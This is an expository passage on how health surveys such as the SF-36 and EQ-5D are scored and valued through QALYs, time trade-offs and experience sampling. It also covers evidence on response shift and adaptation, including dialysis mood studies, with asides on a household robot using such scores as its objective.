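Most of these questions cover the past four weeks, although the ones on physical functioning and general health have no fixed period. Each answer gets a number from 0 to 100, and in RAND's version a scale's score is the average of those numbers. For physical functioning, "limited a lot" counts as 0, "limited a little" as 50 and "not limited at all" as 100. Someone who is limited a lot in two of the ten activities, a little in four and not at all in four therefore scores 60.

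The SF-36 produces eight scores and contains no rule for weighing a point of vitality against a point of pain. Researchers who need a single number usually apply a separate scoring system, the SF-6D, to the answers to some of the questions.

### From answers to a single number

A value set is a table that assigns one number to every pattern of answers, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0. The British value set for the EQ-5D-3L shows how it works. One starts from 1 and subtracts 0.081 if there is any problem at all, then a further amount for each problem. Some problems with usual activities cost 0.036 and moderate pain costs 0.123, so a person with both has a value of

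1 − 0.081 − 0.036 − 0.123 = 0.760

If the same person is also extremely anxious, the score falls by another 0.236 for the anxiety and 0.269 because one answer is now at the worst level, which leaves 0.255. The worst pattern of answers scores −0.594. A negative value means that, judging by their choices, the people who supplied the values considered the state worse than being dead.

Multiplying the value by time gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs:

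QALYs = value of the health state × years spent in it

Schönhuber gives the example of a broken arm that lowers the value of someone's health to 0.8 for six months. If they are in full health for the rest of the year, the year is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 QALYs.

### Three ways of valuing a state

The deductions come from interviews, usually with members of the public who are not in the state they have to value. In a standard gamble, the interviewer describes a health state and offers a choice between living in it for certain and taking a treatment that leads to full health with probability p and to immediate death with probability 1 − p. The interviewer changes p until the respondent cannot choose. Since full health counts as 1 and death as 0, the value of the state h is then

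v(h) = p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0 = p

A respondent who would accept a 20% risk of death, but no more, to avoid living in a health state gives that state a value of 0.8. Someone who dislikes gambling will accept less risk and so appear to value the state more highly, even if they think it just as unpleasant.

The time trade-off replaces risk with years of life. The respondent chooses between t years in the state and a shorter time x in full health, and the interviewer adjusts x until the two are equally attractive. For states better than death, the formula is

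v(h) = x / t

*The Self Time Trade-off (TTO) Instrument* (Richardson, Iezzi and Khan, 2014) gives the example of a person who would give up at most four of ten years, and so values the state at 6/10 = 0.6. The offers usually alternate between long and short times (ten years, then one, then nine, then two) so that the first number the respondent hears does not pull the answer towards it. The formula assumes that each year matters equally. A respondent who cares little about distant years will give them up easily, so the state will score lower than the respondent actually values it.

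On the visual analogue scale, the respondent marks a point on a line, often from 0 for the worst imaginable health to 100 for the best, without making a choice between alternatives. To place the mark on the QALY scale, researchers also need to know where the respondent would put being dead. If the respondent puts the health state at 70, being dead at 10 and full health at 100, its value is (70 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.67. Economists distrust this method because the respondent gives up nothing, and people tend to pick round numbers such as 80 or 85.

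*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) reports the newest British value set, which is based on 1,200 interviews with a representative sample of adults, mostly by video. The interviewers used a version of the time trade-off to value 102 health states, and a statistical model estimated the rest. According to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, each participant valued ten states, and the worst state has a value of −0.567. The health economist Brouwer points out in his advice on the valuation of the EQ-5D-5L that there is no gold standard for either the methods or the values, so nobody can check these numbers against a correct answer.

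When a patient ticks "severe pain", the patient supplies only the description. The number attached to it reflects how many years of imagined life other people would give up to avoid severe pain. In Kahneman's terms, that number is decision utility, mostly that of people imagining the state. Schönhuber reports that Hausman doubts such answers mean much, because hardly anyone has ever considered whether seven years in full health are better than ten in some other condition.

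Health economists ask the public anyway, on the grounds that taxpayers finance the health programmes and therefore have the right to set their priorities, as Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy (2022) summarise in *Well-Being Adjusted Health Expectancy*. This argument is about who may decide how to spend shared money. It gives no reason to think that the public's values match anybody's experience, and it has little force for a household robot, whose owner isn't asking taxpayers to decide anything.

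### Values from people living in the state

An alternative is to ask people who have experienced the health state. Brazier, Rowen and colleagues (2017), in *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*, separate two questions that are often conflated in the debate: whether respondents are patients or members of the public, and whether they value their own health or an imagined state. Patients can value imagined states too, and a large enough sample of the public will include people in many states of health. A Swedish study therefore asked about 45,000 members of the public about their own health. Respondents described it on the EQ-5D and then valued it with a time trade-off and a visual analogue scale, and the researchers used these valuations to estimate a value for each pattern of answers.

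Researchers often call such values "experience-based utility", and Brazier and colleagues object to the name. Someone who has had arthritis for twenty years and does a time trade-off must imagine being in full health, having their condition stay the same for ten years, and dying at the end. Full health may be as hard for them to picture as arthritis is for a healthy person. The answer is still decision utility, although the respondent knows one of the two options well. A mark on a visual analogue scale is closer to a report of the respondent's current state.

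Sampling is also a problem. Only 0.1% of the Swedish respondents, about 46 people, reported the worst level of mobility. The people most affected by their illness may also be the least likely to return a questionnaire, so values for severe states rest on few answers, perhaps from those who cope best.

People usually value their own state of health more highly than the public values it, partly because they have adapted to it, but the difference depends on the illness. Richardson and colleagues had about 8,000 people in six countries complete several health surveys and an online time trade-off about their own health. The table shows how far each group's average fell below the healthy respondents' average.

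| Group | Own time trade-off | EQ-5D | SF-6D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing problems | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Asthma | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Diabetes | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Cancer | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Depression | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Depression is about 1.7 times as bad as diabetes on the EQ-5D, but more than twice as bad by the respondents' own trade-offs. Judged by those trade-offs, the SF-6D gets the loss from the four physical conditions roughly right but underestimates the loss from depression.

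The trade-offs are a shaky standard, though. Half of the respondents would give up less than four months out of ten years, even in exchange for the best possible health and excellent family relationships. Individual answers were also inconsistent when people repeated the exercise. People who feel bad most of the time would still have high values if they were reluctant to die early for religious reasons or because of their children.

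Studies with the visual analogue scale avoid that problem and mostly support giving mental health more weight. In one study that Brazier and colleagues review, 3,376 patients across eight conditions rated their own health, and 2,997 members of the public rated imagined states. Anxiety and depression lowered the patients' ratings more than the public's, while pain and poor mobility lowered them less. In the Swedish data and in a Chinese survey of 120,709 people, anxiety and depression had the largest effect of the five dimensions. But pain had the largest effect among German respondents, as did trouble with usual activities among some 74,000 American patients. Mental illness therefore tends to be worse than outsiders think, but a designer could not derive one agreed correction from that tendency.

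Health authorities have mostly continued to use the public's valuations of health states. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, reports that value sets usually come from the general population and occasionally from patients. Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, estimated an earlier five-level set for England from 996 respondents, but NICE rejected it after reviewers questioned the quality of the data. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade association, reports that NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new set by Rowen and colleagues. That set is also based on the public's choices about imagined states.

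Sweden is the main exception. Its guidelines for deciding which medicines to subsidise have recommended values from people living in the health state being valued. New guidelines apply from 1 October 2026. Quantify Research's *TLV update* (2026) describes them as mainly a consolidation of existing practice, so the recommendation has probably survived, though the summary doesn't confirm this. The question of whose values to use may not arise in countries that don't use QALYs. Copenhagen Economics' *QALY use in selected OECD countries* (2026) lists France, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway among the countries that do, but not Germany or Israel.

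### How the choice of values can reverse a ranking

Suppose the public values a chronic condition at 0.6 and the people who have it value it at 0.8. A health service can afford only one of two treatments. The first cures a patient who would otherwise live with the condition for ten years. The second gives another patient five more years of life with the condition.

| | Public's value (0.6) | Patients' value (0.8) |
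|---|---|---|
| Cure for 10 years | 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4 QALYs | 10 × (1 − 0.8) = 2 QALYs |
| 5 more years with the condition | 5 × 0.6 = 3 QALYs | 5 × 0.8 = 4 QALYs |

The cure is worth more than the extra years if we use the public's value, but less if we use the patients' value. In general, a cure lasting T years is worth more than L extra years of life in the state when T(1 − v) > Lv, or equivalently v < T/(T + L). Here that threshold is 10/15, or about 0.67, which lies between the two values.

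When patients rate their lives more highly, their survival counts for more, but curing them seems less worthwhile. Much smaller disagreements than the one in the example can matter. Richardson and colleagues note that if one method gives a disease a value of 0.85 and another gives it 0.9, a cure looks 50% more effective under the first.

NICE's recent change of value set shows the same arithmetic, although both sets come from the public. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains that the two sets have similar worst values, but the new one gives higher values on average and has a narrower range. Nevega Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching from EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, converted the data from past NICE appraisals to the new values. NICE reports that the extra cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for medicines that do not affect how long people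 live. For a medicine with exactly that increase, the measured benefit would have shrunk by 37% without any change in how patients felt or what they could do.

NICE acknowledges that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out, because treatments for them may become less cost-effective. A machine with a health survey in its objective function would be just as sensitive to the table that converts answers into scores. If the table were updated, the machine could start working on different problems even though its owner's answers had not changed.

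### Asking about feeling, and about life as a whole

Psychologists have instruments that come closer to measuring experienced utility. In experience sampling, a phone or beeper prompts people at random moments to record how they feel. Brazier and colleagues call this the most direct way to measure experienced utility in Kahneman's sense. It is also intrusive, so Kahneman and others developed the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt during each. Because each episode has a beginning and an end, the method records duration separately from feeling, which helps counter the duration neglect that distorts overall judgements.

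There are several ways to summarise such a day. One takes the strongest positive feeling in each episode, subtracts the strongest negative one and multiplies by the length of the episode. Another, called the U-index, is the share of time during which the strongest negative feeling outweighs the strongest positive one. Take a made-up day of 16 waking hours, with feelings rated from 0 to 6:

| Episode | Hours | Strongest positive | Strongest negative | Difference × hours |
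|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Commuting | 2 | 1 | 3 | −4 |
| Evening with friends | 3 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| Housework | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The total is 19 and the U-index is 2/16, or 12.5%. The U-index has the advantage of requiring only a judgement about which of two feelings was stronger, with no assumption that steps on the scale are equal. But if the commute's negative rating rose from 3 to 6, the total would fall to 13 while the U-index stayed at 12.5%. A Benthamite would prefer the total, as long as equal steps in the ratings represent equal steps in feeling.

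Life satisfaction data are much easier to collect. The usual question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life?", often answered on a scale from 0 to 10. On Cantril's ladder, a related measure, people place their lives between the worst and the best possible life for them. Respondents to the Satisfaction with Life Scale rate how much they agree with each of five statements, such as "The conditions of my life are excellent".

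Answers about life satisfaction can replace the public's choices as the source of a value set. Researchers ask the same people about their health and their life satisfaction, and estimate how strongly each health problem is associated with satisfaction. Muszyńska-Spielauer and Luy use this method to weight the years that Europeans spend in poor health. They estimate the weights separately by country, sex and age, so the same limitation can count for more in one country than in another.

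*Happy with Your Capabilities* (Himmler, van Exel and Brouwer, 2020) compares two sets of weights for a questionnaire about older people's opportunities in life, including how much enjoyment they can have. The existing weights came from choices about imagined states, and the new ones from the life satisfaction of 516 people aged 70 or over in Britain. On a scale from 0 to 1, a drop from the best to the second-best level of enjoyment lowers the score by 0.083 with the satisfaction weights and 0.002 with the existing ones. A drop to the third level lowers it by 0.185 and 0.048 respectively. People who choose between imagined lives apparently give little weight to losing some of their enjoyment, as long as some remains. However, cheerful people may tick the better answer to everything, which would exaggerate the weight that enjoyment gets from satisfaction scores.

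### The Benthamite objection

A Benthamite will find little about pleasure or pain in the EQ-5D. Three of its five questions are about what a person can do. The other two are about pain or discomfort and anxiety or depression, so the best possible answer is that nothing is wrong. Two healthy people both score 1, even if one enjoys her days and the other is always bored. A robot that maximised this score would have nothing left to do for either of them. The EQ-5D records only one of Bentham's seven circumstances, intensity, and it does so roughly and only for bad feelings.

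Health surveys largely leave out duration. "Severe pain" today could mean ten minutes or sixteen hours. The QALY formula does multiply by time, but this is the time between questionnaires, and researchers have to assume that the person's state stays the same or changes smoothly in between. If someone has migraines on two days of every thirty, a questionnaire on a randomly chosen day has a one in fifteen chance of falling on an attack. In a trial with thousands of such patients and random dates, about a fifteenth of the answers will come from bad days, so the average will be right. But if a robot has one owner and one questionnaire a year, the attacks will probably not affect the score.

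The SF-36 does better than Benthamites tend to admit. Its four-week recall period would cover the migraines, if the owner remembers them accurately. On its mental health scale, people report how much of the time they have been happy, calm or downhearted, which is a crude measure of how long feelings last. But that scale has only five of the 35 questions, while ten cover physical abilities such as climbing stairs and carrying shopping. A robot that gave all 35 equal weight could therefore raise the score on twice as many questions by improving its owner's physical abilities as by improving their mood. The mental health scale also records how often a feeling was present but not how strong it was, so mild gloom and despair could both be reported as lasting "a good bit of the time".

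The value set makes the score a less direct measure of feeling. A Benthamite might accept a patient's report of severe pain as evidence of how much it hurts, but will object to replacing that report with the years of life strangers would give up to avoid that state. Those strangers also have to predict how the state would feel, and people are bad at such predictions. Asking people already in the state to make the time trade-off only partly solves this problem, because they still have to predict what full health would be like.

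Life satisfaction has the opposite strength and weakness. It isn't restricted to health or to bad feelings, and it needs no value set. But to answer, people have to evaluate their lives by comparing them with other people's lives, their own past, or what they had hoped for. A scientist who has finished her great work after ten miserable years may truthfully say that she is very satisfied. Himmler and colleagues treat such answers as a proxy for experienced utility, as is common in health economics. A Benthamite has to reject life satisfaction as a definition of experienced utility, because the scientist's satisfaction is high even though the sum of her pleasures is low. On Kahneman's later view, the satisfaction question may be the better one, but it still doesn't measure experienced utility.

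### Do the scores predict feeling well enough?

Defenders of health surveys can accept most of this objection and still use the surveys. A thermometer measures the length of a column of liquid, but it is useful for measuring temperature because the length follows temperature closely. Similarly, if people with better health scores also feel better, the scores may serve as a proxy for feeling, whatever the questions are about. The strength of this defense depends on how closely scores and feeling are related.

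Broekharst, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Experienced Utility in Health Economic Evaluation*, gave 2,550 Dutch adults the EQ-5D-5L and scored their answers with values from the Dutch public. The same adults also rated their physical, psychological, social and general health over the past month on ladders running from the worst day to the best. The estimated correlation between the two measures, corrected for measurement error, was 0.60. Broekharst and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that the two instruments measure different things, and they want health economists to use both. Someone defending the EQ-5D as a proxy would have to argue that a correlation of 0.60 is close enough.

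A correlation of 0.60 means that one measure accounts for 36% of the variation in the other. If both followed a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher EQ-5D value would also have the better experience about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for comparing large groups, because individual errors tend to cancel out, but it gives a robot little guidance when it has to decide what to do for one person.

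The ladders may also make the EQ-5D look closer to feeling than it is. They ask about health over the past month, and respondents completed them on the same occasion as the EQ-5D, so a good mood that day could have raised both. The evidence on momentary feeling required for the reply comes from a different kind of question. The everyday-life study by Scharbert and colleagues implies a correlation of about 0.68 between people's average momentary happiness and how happy they said they were in general.

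Together, the two results leave open how closely the EQ-5D follows momentary feeling. Even if the ladders and the question about general happiness measured exactly the same thing, correlations of 0.60 and 0.68 would be compatible with any correlation between EQ-5D values and momentary feeling from −0.18 to nearly 1. The true figure is very unlikely to be negative, since pain and depression feel bad, but only a study that gave people a health survey and also sampled their feelings from moment to moment could show what it is.

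How closely a survey's results track life satisfaction depends heavily on what it asks. In Himmler and colleagues' older sample, answers to five questions about attachment, security, having a role, enjoyment and control explained 63% of the variation in life satisfaction, a correlation of about 0.79. This is stronger than the correlation in the Dutch study, though here too people filled in both questionnaires together. Questions about love and enjoyment seem to predict how people judge their lives better than questions about washing and dressing do.

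Even a high correlation would leave systematic errors, which averaging over more people won't correct. Suppose the table gives too little weight to anxiety and too much to poor mobility, as several of the studies of people's own health suggest. Then a machine that can either install a stairlift or help its owner to worry less will be biased towards the stairlift in every house. The new British set may have reduced this error, since Rowen and colleagues found that it gives anxiety and depression relatively more weight than the old one did.

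A designer who took the Benthamite side could avoid relying on the public's choices by using only the five mood questions of the SF-36. All five are about feelings, two of them about good feelings, and their score needs no value set. The score would still depend on respondents' memory of the past four weeks. It would also treat the step from "none of the time" to "a little of the time" as equal to every other step, though nobody has shown that a person's unhappiness comes in equal steps.

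## When the answer departs from the experience

Even a score based only on those five mood questions depends on what the machine's owner ticks. A person has to take several steps between having a feeling and ticking a box, and each can go wrong. The second premise of the argument for reported well-being, that answers track experience, can still hold despite many such errors, as long as they are small or cancel out.

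### From a feeling to a number

Suppose a man with a bad hip is asked how much of the past four weeks he felt calm. To answer accurately, he must have noticed how he felt, but someone absorbed in his work can be tense for hours and realise it only when he stops. He must then recall the four weeks, and his memory is subject to the distortions that the peak-end experiments revealed.

Next he has to judge what the question covers. Brazier and colleagues mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who read a question about walking and "kind of took it as wheeling". The patient answered honestly about getting around in a wheelchair, but a researcher would have scored the answer as walking.

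After that he has to choose a category, and people adjust categories to whatever they are comparing. *Are They Really That Happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which people estimated that a set of women earned less money than a set of men, yet called the women more financially successful. They had apparently applied a lower standard to women. Health ratings show the same effect. Older adults rated their own health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health "for someone your age" than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the top was labeled only "perfect health", people seemed to take it to mean perfect health for their own age group.

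Finally, the person answering has to decide what to disclose. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, list reasons why a patient might exaggerate how well things are going. Patients may want to please the people who look after them, or fear losing their support if they complain. The owner of a household robot may feel less of this pressure. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to an interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to disclose things, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it.

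### Question order, passing mood and interviewers

Some famous experiments suggested that people more or less make up their answers on the spot. In 1988 Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first (a correlation of −.12), but the correlation was .66 when the dating question came first. In a similar German study from 1991, the correlation between satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life rose from .32 to .67 when people answered the marriage question first.

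The marriage result failed to replicate in 2018, when the Many Labs 2 project, in which dozens of laboratories repeated well-known experiments, tested it on several thousand people. The order of the questions made almost no difference, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. In health research, *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration* reports that when breast cancer patients completed two quality-of-life questionnaires in random order, the order had only a small effect on their scores.

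The order of questions can still matter a lot in some cases. Gallup, the polling company, used to ask Americans about politics just before asking them to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. It then randomly dropped the political questions for half of its respondents, and the economist Angus Deaton found that those who were still asked them rated their lives about 0.6 of a step lower. That is a very large effect for a national average, larger than most economic events produce. It largely disappeared once Gallup put a question about people's personal lives between the political questions and the ladder.

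As with the marriage study, later research has weakened the evidence that passing mood affects reported life satisfaction. In 1983 Schwarz and Gerald Clore telephoned fewer than a hundred people on sunny and rainy days. Those called on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives, unless the caller had drawn their attention to the weather. Thirty years later, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked at about a million Americans and found no reliable link between the day's weather and life satisfaction. In 2017 Stevie Yap and colleagues reported nine further tests of mood effects, with much larger samples than the original experiments, and found mostly small or no effects. A machine that asks its owner about life satisfaction therefore has little need to correct for the weather.

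People also tend to report higher well-being to an interviewer than on a form. Gabriella Conti and Stephen Pudney found this pattern in job satisfaction among British employees, and in British official statistics people report higher well-being by telephone than face to face. A designer who changed the survey method halfway through could mistake the effect of the change for an improvement in people's lives.

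### How repeatable the answers are

If an answer measures something stable, the same person should give a similar answer two weeks later. Alan Krueger and David Schkade tested this with 229 women and found correlations of about .6, both for life satisfaction and for the balance of good and bad feelings over a day. Some of the difference must reflect real changes in the women's lives. Studies that use several years of panel data to allow for such changes estimate the reliability of a single life satisfaction question at around .7.

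Whether .6 is good enough depends on how many people answer. If scores on a scale from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation of 2, the typical random error in one answer is

2 × √(1 − 0.6) ≈ 1.3 points

The typical error in one answer is 1.3 points, so the typical error in the difference between two answers is 1.3 × √2 ≈ 1.8 points. One person's score would have to rise by about 3.5 points before a statistician would call the rise more than chance. For the average score of a thousand people, a rise of about 0.11 would be enough. A robot with one owner would have to ask many times to approach that precision.

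### Whether the answers predict anything

An answer can be repeatable and still have nothing to do with feeling. Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya (2013), in *Sick but satisfied*, note that satisfaction ratings agree with what other people report about the respondent and with brain activity. Ulrich Schimmack and Leann Schneider combined studies that compared people's ratings of their own well-being with ratings by friends and relatives, and found an average correlation of .42. Perfect agreement is unlikely because friends see only part of a person's life, but some of the agreement may come from friends repeating what the person has told them.

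Physiological measures do not have that second problem. Andrew Steptoe and colleagues sampled the happiness of 216 middle-aged British civil servants during the day and measured their cortisol, a hormone linked to stress. The least happy fifth produced 32% more of it over the day than the happiest fifth.

Later behaviour is also useful evidence, because it takes effort or sacrifice. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald found in panel data from Britain, Germany and Australia that people who report low satisfaction with a job, a partner or a neighbourhood are more likely to leave it later. People who call their health poor are also about twice as likely to die over the following years as those who call it excellent, which shows that they know something about their bodies but not that their answers measure pleasure.

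Together, these findings are good evidence that the answers contain information about how people feel. They are weaker evidence for groups whose circumstances might have changed how they answer, most importantly the seriously ill.

### Rating life well despite serious illness

In 1978 David Sackett and George Torrance asked dialysis patients to rate their quality of life on a scale from 0 to 1. The patients' average was .56, while healthy people estimated that it would be .39. This kind of gap appears for many illnesses and has three main explanations.

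Patients may rate life with an illness higher than healthy people do for three reasons. The first is adaptation, in which patients' feelings really do return towards their earlier level. Some adaptation is practical, as in Brazier and colleagues' example of a footballer who takes up a sport that is easier on the knees. The second is response shift, in which the meaning of patients' answers changes. The third is that healthy people misjudge the illness, because they picture the day of the diagnosis or forget everything in life that would stay the same.

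| | Adaptation | Response shift (a new use of the scale) | Error by healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's feeling | Fell, then recovered | Fell and stayed low | Never fell as far as outsiders think |
| Patient's ratings of other conditions | Same as healthy people's | Higher than healthy people's | Same as healthy people's |
| Rank of own illness among other misfortunes | Better than healthy people put it | The same | Better than healthy people put it |
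| Effect of telling healthy people about life with the illness | Closes the gap if they had not foreseen recovery | Little | Closes the gap |

Adaptation and prediction errors by healthy people usually occur together, since anyone who fails to foresee a recovery will predict too much misery. Response shift is the alternative to both, because it implies that the healthy people's predictions may have been right.

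The usual definition of "response shift", which *Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* sets out, has three parts: recalibration, where a person uses the scale differently; reprioritisation, where different parts of life become important to them; and reconceptualisation, where they understand quality of life differently. *Abandoning the language of "response shift"* (2010) objects that this lumps measurement error together with true causes of a better life. The objection is fair. Lacey and colleagues imagine a disabled woman who comes to care less about physical activity and more about spiritual pursuits, and who may really be happier as a result. If she had only changed what she means by "70 out of 100", she would feel no better, so recalibration is the main concern for a measure of experience.

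### Patients' moods through the day

If patients are exaggerating their happiness or forgetting their bad hours, a record of their moods made at the time should show it. Riis and colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people matched by sex, race, and approximate age and education. For a week, the device beeped at random within each 90-minute or two-hour period, and people rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). They also estimated their moods in an ordinary week, looked back on the recorded week, and imagined life in the other group's position.

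| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Mood recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mood as they remembered that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mood they imagined on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Mood they imagined without kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference of 0.13 in recorded mood was not statistically significant, but the true difference may not be zero. The margin of error runs from a small advantage for the patients to a loss of about 0.3 points. Healthy people expected a far larger loss. On average, they thought dialysis would put their mood below neutral, 1.2 points lower than the mood they recorded. Even a loss of 0.3 would be only about a quarter of what they expected.

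The patients had not noticed their own recovery either. They believed they would have been much happier without kidney disease, estimating 1.16, well above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded.

This study deserves its reputation, but it could overstate well-being on dialysis for several reasons. Only 35% of eligible patients agreed to take part. Riis and colleagues gave a short mood questionnaire to 126 of those who declined. The 79% who answered averaged 0.74, almost the same as the participants, but many patients said they were too tired to fill it in. If everyone who didn't answer had been in a neutral mood, the average for the 126 would drop to about 0.58, which is still clearly positive. The study also could not include patients who had already died.

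Patients also missed 28% of the beeps. Riis and colleagues checked that people who missed more beeps were not in better or worse moods on average, but each person could still have ignored the device in their worst hours. Dialysis patients have predictable bad hours. *Using Ecological Momentary Assessment to Redefine Postdialysis Fatigue* covers 156 patients who answered automated telephone calls four times a day, many of whom reported worse mood and more fatigue after treatment. *Diurnal and Daily Symptom Variation in Patients with End Stage Kidney Disease* also found more symptoms on treatment days. Neither result contradicts Riis and colleagues, since both compare patients' treatment days with their other days, not with the days of healthy people. But patients have treatment three days a week, so missed beeps during the bad hours could affect the results.

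Studies also disagree somewhat about how patients fare over years of dialysis. Riis and colleagues found no correlation between mood and time on dialysis (−.06), but *Quality of life, mental health and health beliefs* reports worse quality of life and mental health in patients who had been on dialysis longer. That study compared different patients at one point in time, so those treated longest may have differed in other ways.

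Riis and colleagues admit the biggest gap in the argument. Asking people at random moments removes errors of memory, but a patient might still call a moment "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call the same moment only "slightly pleasant".

### Ratings against rankings

Lacey and colleagues looked for that kind of recalibration in an online study of 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Participants rated the quality of life in 23 situations, from having dandruff to being paralysed from the neck down, and then in a described case of each disease. The scale ran from 0, a life no better than death, to 100, an ideal life. The researchers then ranked each person's ratings.

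Patients rated their own disease higher than people without it did, and also ranked it higher among the 25 situations. Illness had not simply made them more generous with numbers, because that would have raised all their ratings and left their own disease in the same place in the list. Their average across all situations was the same as that of people with neither disease, and lung patients and diabetics did not rate each other's disease differently than healthy people did. The difference in how patients rated and ranked their own disease was clear for diabetes but weaker for lung disease, at least in the ratings, where it was significant only on a one-sided test (P = .04).

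The study also gives a rough estimate of the healthy people's error. The table includes only patients who said their own condition was about as severe as the one described.

| | Lung disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People with neither disease, rating their own lives | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| The same people, rating life with the disease | 54.4 | 63.6 |
| Patients, rating their own lives | 72.3 | 75.9 |
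| Loss that outsiders expected | 28.3 | 19.1 |
| Loss in the patients' own ratings | 10.4 | 6.8 |

The loss is real in both cases, but only a little more than a third of what outsiders expected.

Rankings rule out a general shift in the use of the scale, but not a special leniency towards one's own illness. A lung patient who silently adds "for someone with my lungs" would raise the rating of lung disease alone, which would move it up the list. A patient might also prefer not to believe that their illness is one of the worst. Lacey and colleagues go too far in saying that their method is not subject to recalibration at all.

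### Other attempts to separate the explanations

Recalibration should depend on living with a condition, and not much on whether the condition will end. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients who had just had a colostomy, an operation after which the bowel empties through an opening in the abdomen. Some of the colostomies were permanent and others were reversible. Over six months, the patients with permanent ones adapted and the others did not. Both groups lived with the same daily nuisance, so recalibration is not an obvious explanation for the difference, though patients who expected to be well again may have kept using healthy people's standards. The groups also had different medical histories, since nobody could assign permanence at random.

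Dolan and colleagues tested the healthy observers instead. They asked 645 British people to choose between five years in poor health and three years in full health. Some were also told that they would have "learnt to live" with the condition. This made people about 32 percentage points less likely to choose the shorter, healthy life when the condition was extreme pain, and the effect was similar for extreme depression. It made no detectable difference when the condition was being unable to walk. People seem to expect to get used to being unable to walk, but not to pain or depression. They may well be right about depression, because Dolan and colleagues cite evidence that people do not adapt to mental illness.

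Peeters, Ranchor and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of adaptive abilities on utilities, direct or mediated by mental health?*, asked whether patients who cope well also value their own health more highly. They measured optimism, self-esteem and sense of control in 125 people with rheumatoid arthritis. These traits explained 46% of the variation in mental health, beyond the effect of physical health. Once the researchers controlled for SF-36 scores, the traits explained no further variation in time trade-off values and only 5% in ratings on a line. This fits the idea that good copers value their health more because they feel better. But optimists may report better mental health than other patients who feel the same, which would produce the same pattern.

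The best evidence against complete adaptation comes from panels that began before people fell ill. In 2007 Richard Lucas used two of them, one German and one British, to follow 951 people who became disabled. Their life satisfaction dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, depending on severity, and recovered little over the following years. Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found a recovery of 30% to 50% in British data. Recalibration would hide a loss rather than create one, so these lasting drops are probably real. Mood may have recovered more fully than life satisfaction, but the drops are still a reason not to generalise from 49 dialysis patients to all serious illness.

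### The then-test

The most common way to look for recalibration directly is to ask people to rate their past again. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* describes how this was done with patients who had surgery for a brain tumour. They filled in the EQ-5D before surgery and six months later. Immediately after the second questionnaire, they rated their pre-surgery health again. The nurse told them to judge it as they saw it now, without trying to remember their old answers. Researchers call this third rating the then-test.

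Because patients give the last two ratings on the same day, they presumably use the same standards for both. The calculation is then simple:

recalibration = then-test − first rating

adjusted change = second rating − then-test

Suppose a woman rates her health at 80 before an illness and at 75 a year into it, but now thinks her earlier health deserved 95. The observed change is −5. Adjusted for the 15-point recalibration of her standards, the change is −20, so the observed change understates her loss by three-quarters.

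That conclusion holds only if she remembers her earlier health correctly. If her standards have not changed but she remembers her past health as better than it was, she would give the same three numbers. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, on patients recovering from knee surgery, acknowledges that no valid method separates changed standards from faulty memory. It therefore counts only differences of at least ten points out of 100, which filters out small errors of memory but not large ones. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried to correct for faulty recall in older hospital patients and concluded that it probably does affect such ratings. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, an interview study of how patients answer then-test questions, concludes,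 as its title indicates, that the then-test replaces some biases with others.

The dialysis study gives a reason to doubt the then-test. Patients imagined that life without kidney disease would be happier than healthy people's lives actually were. If they also remember their own healthy years as happier than they were, a then-test would record this mistake as a change of standards.

Reviews of these studies show that how often response shifts are detected depends on the method. In *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023) found that 130 of 150 studies detected at least one response shift, but that those studies detected only 793 (16%) of the 4,868 possible shifts they tested. Most median sizes for recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. In a follow-up to that review, Sawatzky, Verdam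 and colleagues (2024) estimated the chance of detecting a given shift at .30 with the then-test and .14 with statistical models that look for changes in how a person's answers relate to one another.

The follow-up gives an average shift size of 0.30, ignoring direction because an increase can mean opposite things in different studies. Such an average comes out above zero even if every shift is random noise, so 0.30 probably overestimates the typical shift.

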